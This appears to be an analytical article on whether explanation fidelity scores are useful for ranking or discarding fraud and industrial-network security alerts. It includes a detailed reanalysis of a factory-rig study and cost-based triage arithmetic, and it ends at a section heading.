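Suppose a bank's old software writes 1 January 1900 when it doesn't know a customer's date of birth, and by chance most such records in the training data were fraudulent. The classifier now gives 0.88 to a payment with that date and 0.08 to the same payment with a real one. LIME names the date of birth, the surrogate fits almost perfectly, and comprehensiveness is 0.80. All of these alerts could be false, and if the filler date affects thousands of customers, they will fill the front of a queue ranked only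 by fidelity. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, note that an explanation of a wrong prediction can still be faithful, since it may show exactly why the model went wrong. A reviewer who reads the explanation can report the fault, which can't be detected from the fidelity score alone.

A new kind of attack can cause the opposite problem, a true alert with a low score. If an intruder takes over the camera on the factory rig and uses it to send commands to the controller, which no camera has done before, the classifier flags the link because it is unexpected. The rules all come from earlier predictions, so the only one that applies may be loosely relevant, perhaps a rule about devices that contact the controller at odd hours. If that rule needs three elements and GNNExplainer marked one of them, the overlap is 0.33.

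Known but rare attacks can cause the same difficulty. The forest in *UNAD+* had only eight training examples of infiltration and one of SQL injection (an attack that inserts database commands into a web form), and it did not improve the detection of either. A program that learns rules would probably do no better with so few examples. Tests that remove features are also less dependable on unfamiliar cases. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) found that two such tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can mislead when texts come from a different domain than the training data.

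The last example is a true alert with a sensible reason that a linear surrogate can't express. A thief uses a stolen card abroad while the owner's phone is at home. The classifier has learned to flag payments when the phone and the shop are in different countries.

| Phone | Shop | Classifier | Best linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Home | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Home | Abroad | 0.90 | 0.50 |
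| Abroad | Home | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Abroad | Abroad | 0.10 | 0.50 |

With equal weights, no linear combination of the two locations predicts the scores better than a constant 0.50, so R² is 0. An explanation that correctly names both locations also has a comprehensiveness of 0 if the tester removes them by swapping them, because the locations are still different and the classifier score stays at 0.90. Adding a single feature, "phone and shop in different countries", would let the surrogate match all four scores.

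Most interactions are less extreme, but linear surrogates also fitted XGBoost very poorly on network traffic, so interactions may be common in the classifiers that teams use.

### The test in odds form

These counterexamples rule out low fidelity as proof that an alert is false. It could still be evidence if such cases are uncommon, and that is a matter of counting. The odds that an alert is true are the number of true alerts for every false one, and a fidelity score changes them as follows:

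odds after seeing the fidelity = odds before × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = share of true alerts with this fidelity / share of false alerts with this fidelity

Suppose 10% of true alerts and 40% of false ones have a fidelity below 0.5. The likelihood ratio for a low score is then 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. In the earlier card payment example, the classifier raised 135 true alerts and about 5,000 false ones, so the odds that an alert was true were 0.027. A low score reduces these odds to about 0.007, and the chance that the alert is true falls from 2.6% to 0.7%. The likelihood ratio for a score of 0.5 or more is 0.90/0.60, or 1.5, which raises the chance only to 3.9%.

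In the version of that example where fraud makes up 1% of payments and 65% of alerts are true, a low-fidelity alert would still have a 31% chance of being true. Low fidelity therefore doesn't imply a fixed probability that an alert is false, even if the likelihood ratio stays the same.

A ratio of 1 means that fidelity is uninformative. The ratio for low scores can also be above 1, which means that alerts with low fidelity are true more often than the rest. A fault like the filler date could cause this by adding many false alerts with high fidelity.

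### Comparing alerts with similar classifier scores

A likelihood ratio calculated from the whole queue can be misleading. In this invented example, fidelity depends only on the classifier score.

| Classifier score | True alerts | True, low fidelity | False alerts | False, low fidelity | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.9 | 200 | 40 | 200 | 40 | 1 |
| About 0.6 | 60 | 42 | 540 | 378 | 1 |
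| All alerts | 260 | 82 | 740 | 418 | 0.56 |

Low fidelity is equally common in true and false alerts with similar classifier scores: 20% of each have low fidelity at scores of about 0.9, and 70% of each at about 0.6. Fidelity therefore tells a reviewer who knows the classifier score nothing more about whether an alert is true. But across the whole queue, low fidelity appears to cut the odds that an alert is true almost in half, because alerts with lower classifier scores are more often false and also more often have low fidelity.

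A team that multiplied a low-fidelity alert's odds of being true by 0.56 would count the same evidence twice. An alert with a score of about 0.6 has a 10% chance of being true, but the team would put that chance below 6% if the alert's fidelity was low. Conversely, a ratio of 1 across the whole queue can hide a real difference among alerts with similar scores.

Fidelity scores are likely to be linked to classifier scores, because comprehensiveness can't exceed the classifier score, and predictions near the boundary between classes tend to have both uncertain scores and unstable neighbourhoods. The likelihood ratio should therefore be estimated from alerts with similar classifier scores, and used to multiply the odds only for alerts with those scores.

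Measuring the effect of fidelity among alerts with similar classifier scores requires many reviewed alerts. At a precision of 2.6%, 1,000 alerts include about 26 true ones, so dividing the alerts into five bands by classifier score leaves about five true alerts per band. A logistic regression that predicts the reviewers' verdicts from the fidelity and classifier scores uses the data better because it estimates the effect of fidelity at a given classifier score without dividing the alerts into bands.

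### Right and wrong predictions about molecules

*Combining Sub-Symbolic and Symbolic Methods for Explainability* provides the clearest evidence for the argument. Its score is the overlap between a learned rule and GNNExplainer's subgraph. The researchers learned the rules from 530 molecules and used another 800 for testing. A graph neural network had predicted that half of the molecules cause mutations and half do not.

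| Predicted class | Right predictions | Their mean fidelity | Wrong predictions | Their mean fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes mutations | 371 | 0.96 | 29 | 0.66 |
| Does not | 374 | 0.82 | 26 | 0.44 |

In both classes, fidelity was much lower for wrong predictions than for correct ones, by 0.30 and 0.38. The researchers took this as support for their measure, but said the difference might not be enough to identify a wrong prediction clearly.

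Averages don't give a likelihood ratio, because very different sets of scores can have the same average. Suppose each molecule has a single score of either 0 or 1. If the 371 right predictions average 0.96, then 15 of them score 0, and if the 29 wrong ones average 0.66, then 10 of them do. The likelihood ratio for a score of 0 is 0.12, which is strong evidence of an error. Yet 15 of the 25 molecules with that score are right predictions, because right predictions are much more common overall. All 29 wrong predictions could also have scored about 0.66, in which case a threshold of 0.5 would catch none of them.

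The small number of errors adds to the uncertainty. Even if exactly 10 of the 29 wrong predictions scored 0, the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 53%.

Part of the difference may come from the rules. Among the rules for molecules that don't cause mutations, average fidelity ranged from 0.64 for a rule about five-carbon rings to 1 for a rule about phosphorus atoms. If wrong predictions fall more often under the low-scoring rules, their average will be lower even when each rule fits them as well as it fits other molecules. This can't explain the whole difference for this class, because the wrong predictions' average of 0.44 is lower than the average for any rule. Comparing right and wrong predictions under the same rule would show how much of the difference remains. The original comparison also doesn't account for the network's confidence, so the classifier score might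 have identified the same errors.

The counts are also puzzling because they imply that 93% of the predictions were right, whereas the paper gives the network's accuracy as 85%. One possible reason is that some of the test molecules were in the network's training data, on which it may behave more regularly than on new cases.

The hardest condition to carry over to alerts is that errors were rare. Only 7% of the predictions about molecules were wrong, so an error could well be a departure from the network's usual behaviour. In the card payment example, 97% of alerts are false, so false alerts are the classifier's usual behaviour when it flags something, and rules learned from its positive predictions would mostly describe false alerts. Errors were also far more common among the 105 factory rig alerts on which Himmelhuber and colleagues later tried the score than among the molecule predictions.

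### Right and wrong predictions about matching records

Teofili and colleagues compared right and wrong predictions in entity matching, the task of deciding whether two records, such as two shop listings for a camera, describe the same thing. They tested three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B, on ten datasets. Some explanations came from post-hoc methods, which alter the records and observe how the answer changes. Others were self-explanations, in which the model scores the importance of each feature when it gives its answer.

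To measure faithfulness, the researchers removed the most important features according to each explanation, from the top 10% up to the top 90%. They calculated F1, which combines precision and recall, at each step and then took the area under the resulting curve. If an explanation identifies the right features, F1 drops sharply in the early steps and the area is small. A lower value therefore means a more faithful explanation, so a negative difference in this table means that explanations were more faithful when the prediction was right.

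| Explanation | Area for right predictions minus area for wrong ones |
|---|---|
| Claude's own, with no examples in the prompt | −0.471 |
| Claude's own, with step-by-step reasoning | −0.480 |
| Claude's own, with ten examples in the prompt | −0.090 |
| ChatGPT-5's and Llama's own | Between −0.05 and 0 |
| Post-hoc methods, all three models | About 0 |

The post-hoc explanations were about equally faithful for right and wrong predictions. This counts against the argument, because explanations of alerts are usually post-hoc. They were also much more faithful than the self-explanations, with areas below 0.1 on almost all the datasets. A good explanation method seems to describe errors as accurately as correct predictions.

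Claude's self-explanations did differ strongly. Teofili and colleagues suggest that difficult cases may cause both wrong answers and muddled explanations. But adding ten examples to the prompt removed about four-fifths of the difference. The researchers also tested whether the changes that each model said would reverse its answer did so. Claude's suggestions worked less often for right predictions than for wrong ones when the prompt had no examples, but more often with either of the other prompts. A signal that depends so much on the prompt is a poor basis for judging alerts.

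F1 is also an awkward measure for wrong predictions. If the researchers compared answers with the true labels, as is usual, a group of only wrong predictions starts with an F1 of 0. Removing the features behind those errors can't lower F1 and may raise it, so a faithful explanation could look unfaithful. This may explain some of Claude's difference, although the same problem would affect the other models.

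The results are averages for whole datasets, and the wrong predictions include missed matches as well as false matches, whereas an alert queue contains only positive predictions. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a useful difference in fidelity between true and false alerts, but it gives no reason to expect one from post-hoc explanations.

### Signals from what an explanation contains

Explanations can help to detect errors in ways that don't involve fidelity. In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) used the size of explanations. Their program explains the prediction for each image with a set of pixels. It proves that the predicted class stays the same however the other pixels change within a small limit, and that no pixel in the set can be left out. Every explanation passes the same test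 of sufficiency, so fidelity in this sense doesn't vary. For one network that reads handwritten digits, explanations averaged 177 pixels for right predictions and 399 for wrong ones.

On 500 right and 500 wrong predictions, size detected errors about as well as the network's confidence did. A classifier that used both was correct 82% of the time for digits and 73% for traffic signs, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are for the two signals together, so they don't show how much adding size improves on confidence alone.

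Explanation size is also less reliable for unfamiliar inputs. Wu and colleagues altered the digits to fool the network. When the network still classified an altered digit correctly, the explanation averaged 466 pixels, more than the average for its wrong predictions on ordinary digits. A size limit chosen on ordinary images would reject many of these correct predictions, much as a fidelity threshold could reject correct alerts about a new kind of attack.

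*Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (Ye and Durrett, 2021) tested whether explanations help predict which of a model's answers are right, beyond what the model's own confidence provides. Ye and Durrett gave three new sets of questions to a language model trained to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. For each set, they used 500 answers already marked right or wrong to train a second program, which then predicted whether the model's other answers were right. One version of this program used the model's probabilities and simple facts about the text, such as its length and the types of words in it. Another also used the weights that LIME gave to each type of word.

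| Questions | Model's highest probability only | Probabilities and text | With LIME weights added |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a misleading sentence added to the passage | 62.6% | 63.6% | 70.3% |
| Trivia | 67.0% | 71.2% | 72.0% |
| Requiring several steps of reasoning | 63.1% | 64.7% | 65.7% |

LIME's weights improved accuracy by 6.7 percentage points on the passages with a misleading sentence, where an explanation can show that the model relied on the wrong words. On the other two sets, the gain was 1 point or less. Explanations can therefore add information to the classifier score, but perhaps not much unless the errors have a recognisable cause. Ye and Durrett also let the program learn which weights go with errors from answers marked right or wrong, instead of assuming that a poor fit means a wrong answer.

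Weerts and colleagues used explanations of fraud alerts in a similar way. For each new alert, their method finds past cases with similar SHAP values and calculates the share that turned out to be positive, giving the closest matches the most weight. They simulated a reviewer who relied on this share and compared the resulting ranking of alerts with a ranking by classifier score. The method mostly did better on three of four datasets, including real fraud data from the Dutch bank, and worse on the fourth, which was about people's incomes. On the fraud data, it typically needed at least 20 past cases to beat the classifier score.

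This improvement comes from the verdicts on earlier cases that the classifier treated in the same way. SHAP values always add up to the classifier score, so differences in that kind of fidelity can't explain it. The method could catch the alerts caused by the filler date once reviewers had closed enough of them as false. It would help much less with the camera attack, which has no similar past cases.

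## A test on alerts from an industrial network

Himmelhuber and colleagues tested their overlap score on 105 alerts from the factory rig, knowing which came from staged attacks. Their main result is that keeping only alerts with an explanation removed 66% of the false ones, and that adding fidelity to the filter raised this to 93%. In the full results, fidelity worked fairly well for ranking these alerts but badly for deciding which to discard.

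### The rig and the staged attacks

The rig imitates a production line that measures the height of objects for quality control. Its controller publishes readings on a data server for use by applications on nearby computers, called edge servers. The rig also includes a simulated development team, whose computers fetch past readings from a database called the historian and occasionally visit the internet.

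The classifier is a graph neural network, trained on a graph of normal operation with 4,347 nodes and more than 37,000 links. *An energy-based model for neuro-symbolic reasoning on knowledge graphs* (Dold and Soler Garrido, 2021) describes a training graph from the same rig with the same number of nodes, recorded over about 50 minutes. The two graphs probably come from the same recording. If so, the training data covers only what five applications and a handful of computers did in that time, and a weekly backup would look like an anomaly.

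The researchers staged 11 scenarios of five types:

- Application activity: an application writes to variables it normally reads, or accesses variables unrelated to its usual ones, as App4 did.
- Web traffic (HTTPS): a computer outside the development team contacts the historian or the internet, or an unusually large transfer involves an internet address.
- Remote login (SSH): the historian logs in to the store of applications, a development computer logs in to an edge server, or one edge server logs in to another.
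- Credential use: someone accesses the controller's data server from a development computer.
- Network scan: a computer tries machines it doesn't usually contact, or addresses that belong to no machine.

Soler Garrido, Dold and Frank (2021), in *Machine learning on knowledge graphs for context-aware security monitoring*, had already rated five of the 11 scenarios as highly suspicious, four as suspicious and two as merely unexpected. Their tests also included harmless new behaviour, such as a development computer contacting the historian for the first time, in the same way as its neighbours. False alerts in the later study are presumably about behaviour of this kind. A true alert is one that belongs to a staged scenario, so an alert about an application that starts writing to a variable counts as true, although the same behaviour might be harmless in a real factory.

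The test data contained 1,367 events. The classifier flagged 105 of them, 64 correctly and 41 wrongly, for a precision of 61%. The study doesn't report how many staged events the classifier failed to flag, so the losses discussed here are only among its alerts and don't include any attacks it missed.

### Sixteen rules and two filters

The program DL-Learner produced the rules. It searches for short descriptions that fit a set of positive examples (here, events the network classified as suspicious) but not a set of negative ones (ordinary events). Himmelhuber (2024), whose dissertation *Combining Symbolic and Sub-symbolic Methods for explaining Graph Neural Networks* covers the same experiment, adds that a rule had to classify more than 50% of the examples correctly, which is a low threshold when the two sets are similar in size.

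The test produced sixteen rules, and a second program turned them into sentences. One rule describes write operations by App5, and another describes access by App3 from the development network. Some rules are much broader. One "security breach" rule matches any network connection that uses SSH, and one "network scan" rule matches anything addressed to port 22, the usual port for SSH.

The first filter keeps an alert if at least one rule covers it. The second also requires a fidelity above zero, which means GNNExplainer marked at least one of the elements the rule needs. The App4 alert passes both filters.

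### Three groups of alerts

The two filters divide the queue into three groups.

| Group | Alerts | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation, fidelity above zero | 42 | 39 | 3 | 93% |
| Explanation, zero fidelity | 36 | 25 | 11 | 69% |
| No explanation | 27 | 0 | 27 | 0% |
| Whole queue | 105 | 64 | 41 | 61% |

Together the filters remove 38 of the 41 false alerts, which is the 93% in the headline. But the first filter removes 27 of those 38 because they had no explanation. It doesn't use fidelity scores, and it removes no true alerts. The fidelity filter removes the other 11 false alerts but also removes 25 true ones, more than two for every false alert.

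The alerts that the fidelity filter removes are true more often than those in the queue as a whole. Discarding 36 of the original 105 alerts at random would have lost about 22 true ones on average, three fewer than the filter lost.

Zero fidelity is still evidence that an alert with an explanation is false. Among the 78 explained alerts, 25 of the 64 true ones (39%) and 11 of the 14 false ones (79%) had zero fidelity. The likelihood ratio is 0.39/0.79, or about 0.5, so zero fidelity halves the odds that an explained alert is true, from 4.6 to 2.3, although the alert is still probably true.

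Across the whole queue, this group's 11 false alerts are only 27% of all 41, so the ratio becomes 0.39/0.27, or about 1.5. A reviewer who learns that an alert has an explanation with zero fidelity should therefore think it more likely to be true than before, because having an explanation raises the probability more than the zero score lowers it. None of the 27 alerts without an explanation was true, but a filter that keeps only scores above zero treats these 36 alerts the same way.

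The three groups work well for ranking alerts. A reviewer with time for 42 alerts would find 39 true ones by starting at the top, compared with about 34 by opening explained alerts in random order and 26 by picking at random from the whole queue. The three-group order has an AUROC of 0.90. Sorting only by whether an alert has an explanation gives 0.83, so fidelity accounts for the smaller part of the benefit.

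That smaller part depends on 14 false alerts. If the alerts were independent, a difference in fidelity this large would arise by chance about once in a hundred experiments.

The 93% precision of the top group also reflects the unusually high share of true alerts in the queue. Suppose a queue holds 10,000 alerts, of which 100 are true, and that true and false alerts fall into the three groups in the same proportions as on the rig. The top group would then contain about 61 true alerts and 720 false ones (8% true), and the middle group would contain the other 39 true alerts among about 2,700 (1.4% true). The ranking would still be useful, because the share of true alerts would be nearly eight times higher in the top group than in the whole queue, but a high fidelity score would not be enough to confirm an alert.

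### Losses by type of attack

The losses were very uneven. In every row of this table, the study lists all the true alerts as having an explanation.

| Type | True | True, fidelity above zero | False | False, with explanation | False, fidelity above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application activity | 11 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Web traffic | 23 | 18 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Remote login | 8 | 8 | 14 | 5 | 3 |
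| Credential use | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Network scan | 18 | 4 | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Stated total | 64 | 39 | 41 | 14 | 3 |

Among the explained alerts for credential use, all three true alerts had fidelity scores above zero, and none of the three false ones did. For web traffic, the first filter had already removed all six false alerts, so the fidelity filter could only remove true ones, and it removed five.

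Results were worst for network scans, where the number of true alerts fell from 18 to 4. All five false scan alerts with explanations had zero fidelity, but so did 78% of the true ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.8. A zero score therefore does very little to distinguish true scan alerts from false ones. The overall ratio of 0.5 averages over attack types where fidelity worked very well and types where it barely worked, so a different mix of attacks would have produced a different ratio.

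The rule about port 22 may explain many of the zeros. Himmelhuber and colleagues explain that the scanning computer also tries machines it normally contacts, but on port 22 instead of the usual HTTPS port. The rule depends only on the port, so if GNNExplainer marks an unfamiliar destination instead, the score is 0, even though the alert is true and both the port and the destination indicate a scan. This is a guess, because the study shows the subgraph only for the App4 alert.

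The loss may also be less serious than it looks, because a single scan produces many alerts. In the version of the test that Dold and Soler Garrido describe, one edge computer ran the whole scan, so a reviewer who sees four alerts about that computer will probably find the scan without the other 14. The five lost alerts about application activity could matter more if each concerns a different action. Counting detected incidents as well as alerts would have shown how serious the loss was.

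Repeated alerts weaken the statistics as well. Soler Garrido and colleagues point out that one connection can add several links to the graph, each with its own score. Some of the 105 alerts may therefore describe the same event, and the one-in-a-hundred figure is too optimistic.

All three false alerts that passed both filters concerned remote logins. Development computers on the rig routinely use SSH to reach the application store, so a rule that matches every SSH connection will also match harmless ones. If the classifier flags connections simply because they use SSH, GNNExplainer marks SSH, and the explanation is faithful even though the alert is false.

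The true alerts in the five rows add up to 63, not the published 64, and the explained alerts to 77, not 78. The missing alert seems to be a remote login, since the study lists 23 alerts of that type but only 8 true and 14 false ones. It lists 13 of the 23 as explained. There may have been nine true remote-login alerts, all with explanations. Or one of the nine may have had none, in which case the first filter lost a true alert and the "0%" for unexplained alerts should be 1 in 28. According to the text, the rules covered every true alert, but this can't be confirmed from the table, and the dissertation has the same numbers.

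### Scores that are almost all zero or one

The dissertation gives an average fidelity of 0.61 for true alerts and 0.07 for false ones, and Himmelhuber takes the gap as support for the measure. These averages match the shares of alerts with a score above zero, which are 39 of 64 true alerts (0.61) and 3 of 41 false ones (0.07). Since no score can exceed 1, the averages can match the shares only if nearly every positive score was 1 or the calculation used a yes-or-no version of the score.

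The second explanation is quite plausible, because several of the rules have two conditions and should produce some partial overlaps. In either case, the reported scores cannot rank the 42 alerts in the top group, and a lower threshold would not have kept any of the 25 lost alerts, since any minimum from 0.1 to 0.9 makes the same cut.

The average for false alerts also counts the 27 alerts without an explanation as zeros, which mixes coverage with fidelity. Among the false alerts that had an explanation, the average is 3/14, or 0.21. With that average, the gap between true and false alerts shrinks from 0.54 to 0.40.

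The dissertation also tests GNNExplainer on data from the rig, and the result casts doubt on the zeros. When the network received only the subgraph that GNNExplainer had marked, its prediction changed in 38% of cases, so in those cases the subgraph was not sufficient for the prediction. The subgraphs left out 96% of the edges on average, so a relevant element could easily be missing.

The 36 alerts with zero fidelity may be the ones for which GNNExplainer's subgraph failed this test, which is worth checking. If they are, many of the zeros reflect a bad reference subgraph rather than a bad rule. Himmelhuber's own subgraph method, RERE, could provide an alternative reference. It deletes edges one at a time and rejects any deletion that would change the prediction, so its subgraphs always pass.

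### Rules learned from the alerts they filter

The first filter's perfect record depends on where the rules came from, and they appear to have been fitted to some or all of the alerts they later filtered. Himmelhuber and colleagues describe taking events from the test, ranking them by how suspicious the network rated them, and comparing, for example, the top entry with similar baseline events to obtain examples for DL-Learner. They do not mention setting any alerts aside.

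The rules support this reading. Several name a particular application, so the rule about App5's write operations would not cover the same operations by App2 the next day. There is also one rule for every six or seven alerts (16 rules for 105 alerts), so it is not surprising that the rules cover all the true alerts.

*Combining Sub-Symbolic and Symbolic Methods for Explainability* used separate molecules for learning and testing. In the dissertation, a different method that learns decision trees from the rig's alerts also keeps 20% of its data for testing. Setting aside alerts in the same way would have shown how many new true alerts the 16 rules cover.

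Choosing examples from the top of the list creates a further problem. If true alerts tend to rank higher, as they should with a decent classifier, the rules will mostly describe true alerts, and the false ones lower down will more often have no explanation. A missing explanation could then indicate little more than a low classifier score. This affects the fidelity scores less, because GNNExplainer produces its subgraphs without using the rules.

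### The missing comparison with the classifier score

The researchers had a score for every alert but did not report how well that score alone ranked the 105 alerts. The network's AUROC of 0.84 measures its performance on the test data rather than the ranking within the alerts, so it is not comparable with the 0.90 for the three groups.

Earlier work on the rig suggests that the classifier score could be a strong competitor. Dold and Soler Garrido wanted a model that sorts events by severity, to help analysts decide what to look at first. Their model put highly suspicious events near the top and expected ones near the bottom, most clearly in lists restricted to one component, such as a single development computer. They also tried two standard models, RESCAL and TransE, which gave nearly all events either a high or a low score and separated the severity levels poorly.

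Soler Garrido and colleagues found some exceptions, notably for write operations, which were rare in the training data. They suggest that analysts compare each score with the usual score for that component instead of using one threshold for all components. The 2022 study used a different network, so its scores might have ranked the alerts less well. But a comparison would have needed no new data, and without it nobody can tell whether fidelity improved the ranking.

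### The researchers' advice and the patent applications

Himmelhuber and colleagues report that the second filter misses 39% of the true alerts. They warn that these could include critical alerts, and suggest that an expert may prefer to use fidelity to prioritise alerts. Their data support this advice better than they support the 93% in their summary. They also give the loss as 23% of all alerts, which sounds milder only because it divides the 25 missed alerts by the whole queue.

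They also expect explanations to save time on the remaining alerts. But no analyst took part in the experiment, and professional fraud analysts in the study by Amarasinghe and colleagues worked more slowly with explanations than with the score alone.

*Method and System for Explaining and Filtering Cybersecurity Alerts* (European Patent Office, 2024), a patent application filed in July 2022, describes much the same system. Its abstract describes one component that removes every alert without an explanation and another that puts the remaining explanations into words, but it does not mention fidelity. The application therefore uses the filter that, according to the study's text, lost no true alerts. That filter's success also depends most on rules fitted to known events, so it would remove alerts about any kind of attack that no rule describes.

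A separate patent application, which the European Patent Office (2024) published two weeks later, instead describes a method that turns the estimated probability of each link into a priority score. The score is used to draw attention to the events most likely to matter for security. The method needs neither explanations nor examples of past attacks.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the 2022 study. The dissertation reanalyses the same 105 alerts, and the experiment with molecules used the same score but had no alert queue. Even a small replication could be useful. Researchers could learn the rules from one period, apply them to alerts from a later one, and record each alert's classifier score, coverage and fidelity before anyone investigates it.

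## Whether to rank, discard or hand over alerts with low scores

When an alert has a low fidelity score, a team can rank it lower, discard it, or hand it over, which means withholding the classifier's answer and letting a person decide the case. These options differ mainly in who sees the case afterwards.

| Response | Who sees the case | Cost if the low score was misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | A reviewer, if there is time | A true alert waits longer |
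| Discarding | Nobody | The team misses a fraud or an attack |
| Handing over | A person, without the machine's answer | The person does work that the machine could have done |

Discarding an alert requires much stronger evidence than ranking it low, because reviewers never see a discarded alert and so can't correct the mistake, as they still can if they eventually open a low-ranked one.

### The cost of a review and the cost of a miss

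Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from the principle that one should choose the action with the lowest expected cost, which can mean acting on the less likely possibility. A bank may sensibly refuse a very large card payment that is probably legitimate, because it would lose so much if the payment were fraudulent.

For an alert, let p be the chance that it is true, R the cost of a review and M the cost of a miss. Assume for now that a reviewer always recognises a true alert in time to prevent the loss. A review then costs R whether the alert is true or false. Discarding the alert costs nothing if it is false and M if it is true, which is p × M on average. Discarding is cheaper when p × M < R, or

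p < R / M.

In an invented example where a review costs 50 and a miss costs 5,000, discarding an alert costs less on average than reviewing it only if the alert has less than a 1% chance of being true. Discarding costs an average of 25 at a 0.5% chance and 150 at a 3% chance.

The limit depends only on the ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a review. If a team is confident that a miss costs about 100 times as much as a review, it can set the limit at 1% without pricing either one. This is useful because Lee, Fan and colleagues warn in *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* that attempts to put a price on every factor usually give misleading results.

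*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) uses a slightly different limit, the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss. With costs of 50 and 5,000, this gives 0.99%. The formula counts the cost of an investigation only when the alert is false, but reviewers spend time on true alerts too, so R / M fits a review queue better. The choice hardly matters when a miss is so expensive, but if a miss cost only 100, R / M would give a limit of 50% and the paper's formula would give 33%.

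The limit is higher if reviewers make mistakes. In the experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues, professional fraud analysts who saw a classifier score caught about half of the frauds. At that rate, a review prevents only half of the expected loss, so the limit doubles to 2%.

The cost of a miss also varies from alert to alert. In Elkan's card example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of the payment. If a review costs 5, the limit is 10% for a payment of 50 and 0.1% for a payment of 5,000. A single limit for both would discard too many alerts on large payments or keep too many on small ones.

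Lee and colleagues conclude that if responding to an attack costs more than the damage it does, a team should usually just log it. On their relative scale, a simple network scan does 2 units of damage and costs 5 to respond to, so the team would only log it. But they count each step of an attack separately, and a scan can be the start of a break-in, which they rate at up to 100 units of damage. If one scan in 20 led to such a break-in, the expected damage from a scan would be 7 units, and responding would be worthwhile.

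### Applying the limit to fidelity scores

Before comparing a fidelity score with the limit, a team has to find out how often alerts with that score are true, because a score of 0.01 does not mean a 1% chance that the alert is true. Those rates are known for the factory rig.

| Group of alerts | Share true | Cost of reviewing all | Cost of discarding all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation, fidelity above zero | 39 of 42 (93%) | 2,100 | 195,000 |
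| Explanation, zero fidelity | 25 of 36 (69%) | 1,800 | 125,000 |
| No explanation | 0 of 27 (0%) | 1,350 | 0 |

The zero-fidelity group's rate of 69% is far above the 1% limit. Discarding the group would make sense only if a review cost more than two-thirds as much as a miss. Several of its alerts may come from the same attack, which would make the estimate of 125,000 too high, but missing even one attack would cost more than reviewing all 36 alerts.

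Only the alerts without an explanation are candidates for discarding, and that would be for lack of coverage rather than low fidelity. The evidence for discarding even these is thin. None of the 27 was a true alert, but the underlying share of true alerts could still plausibly be as high as 10%. Discarding the group saves 1,350, and missing one true alert among them would cost nearly four times that.

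Discarding low-fidelity alerts looks more attractive when true alerts are rare. In the earlier card payment example, about 2,000 false alerts and 13.5 true ones had low fidelity on average. A low-fidelity alert therefore had a 0.7% chance of being true, which is below the limit. Discarding them all would save about 100,000 in reviews and lose about 67,500 in missed fraud.

That gain depends on the example's invented likelihood ratio of 0.25. With a ratio above about 0.37, the chance would exceed 1% and the team should keep the alerts. The ratio was about 0.5 among the explained alerts on the rig, and that ratio would give a chance of 1.3% here.

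The limit also depends on accurate probabilities. Chowdhury and Tanvir therefore calibrate the classifier scores first, so that about 2% of the alerts with a score of 0.02 are true. As a safeguard, they also investigate uncertain alerts whose probability is below the limit. In their simulation, however, the limit was 9% and "uncertain" meant a probability between 45% and 55%, so every uncertain alert was already above the limit and the safeguard could never change a decision. To be useful, the uncertain range would have to be around the limit. For example, a team with a 1% limit could keep an alert with an estimated probability of 0.8% if the true probability might be 2%.

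### When ranking amounts to discarding

If reviewers on the rig had time for only 42 alerts and ranked them by fidelity, they would find 39 true ones, the same 39 kept by the filter that Himmelhuber and colleagues tested. The other 25 true alerts would remain in the queue, unread. With time for 60 alerts, the reviewers could expect to find 51 or 52 true ones, and with time for 78 they would find all 64, whereas the filter would limit them to 39 however much time they had.

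Many alert queues are too long for reviewers to finish. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) cites earlier work in which large organisations faced up to 232 incidents (groups of related alerts) a day and never resolved 51% of them. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) cites a study in which security teams ignored 62% of alerts. Reviewers of such queues may never reach the low-ranked alerts, so ranking an alert low can have the same effect as discarding it.

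Freitas and colleagues report that users of Microsoft Defender, a security product, kept its default ranking of incidents in 97.4% of 354,403 sessions. Whoever chooses the default order therefore largely decides which incidents people see. The figure doesn't show that users agreed with the order, since some may never have thought about it.

*An Explainable AI-Based Alert Triage Framework for Security Operations Centres* (Poinkar and Kazi, 2026) describes a system that lowers the urgency of alerts more than about 15 minutes old. If a team added fidelity to such a ranking, an alert ranked low because of a poor explanation would drop further while it waited. Attackers can also lengthen the queue on purpose. Lee and colleagues warn that a flood of reports may force an overloaded team to raise its thresholds and ignore real attacks.

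In *A new perspective on classification*, Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022) prove that when a team doesn't know how many cases it will have time for, the best order puts the cases with the highest expected payoff first. In their model, each place in the queue has a probability that someone reaches it, and this probability never increases further down the queue.

The expected payoff of reviewing an alert is p × M − R, where p is the probability of fraud, M is the amount at stake and R is the cost of a review. Suppose one alert has a 5% chance of being a fraud worth 20,000, another has a 30% chance of being a fraud worth 1,000, and each review costs 50. The payoffs are then 950 and 250. If the reviewer always reaches the first alert in the queue and reaches the second alert half the time, putting the larger payoff first gives an expected total of 950 + 125 = 1,075. The opposite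 order gives 250 + 475 = 725. The proof by Vanderschueren and colleagues uses the same comparison, because swapping two cases that are in the right order can never raise the total.

The alert that is less likely to be true ranks first here, so sorting by that likelihood alone would be a mistake. Fidelity affects the payoff only if it changes the estimate of p.

The formula also shows why an overloaded team gains little by discarding alerts. Alerts below the cost limit are the ones with a negative payoff, so ranking by payoff already puts them last. Discarding them saves review time only if reviewers would otherwise have reached them.

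### REX and handing over

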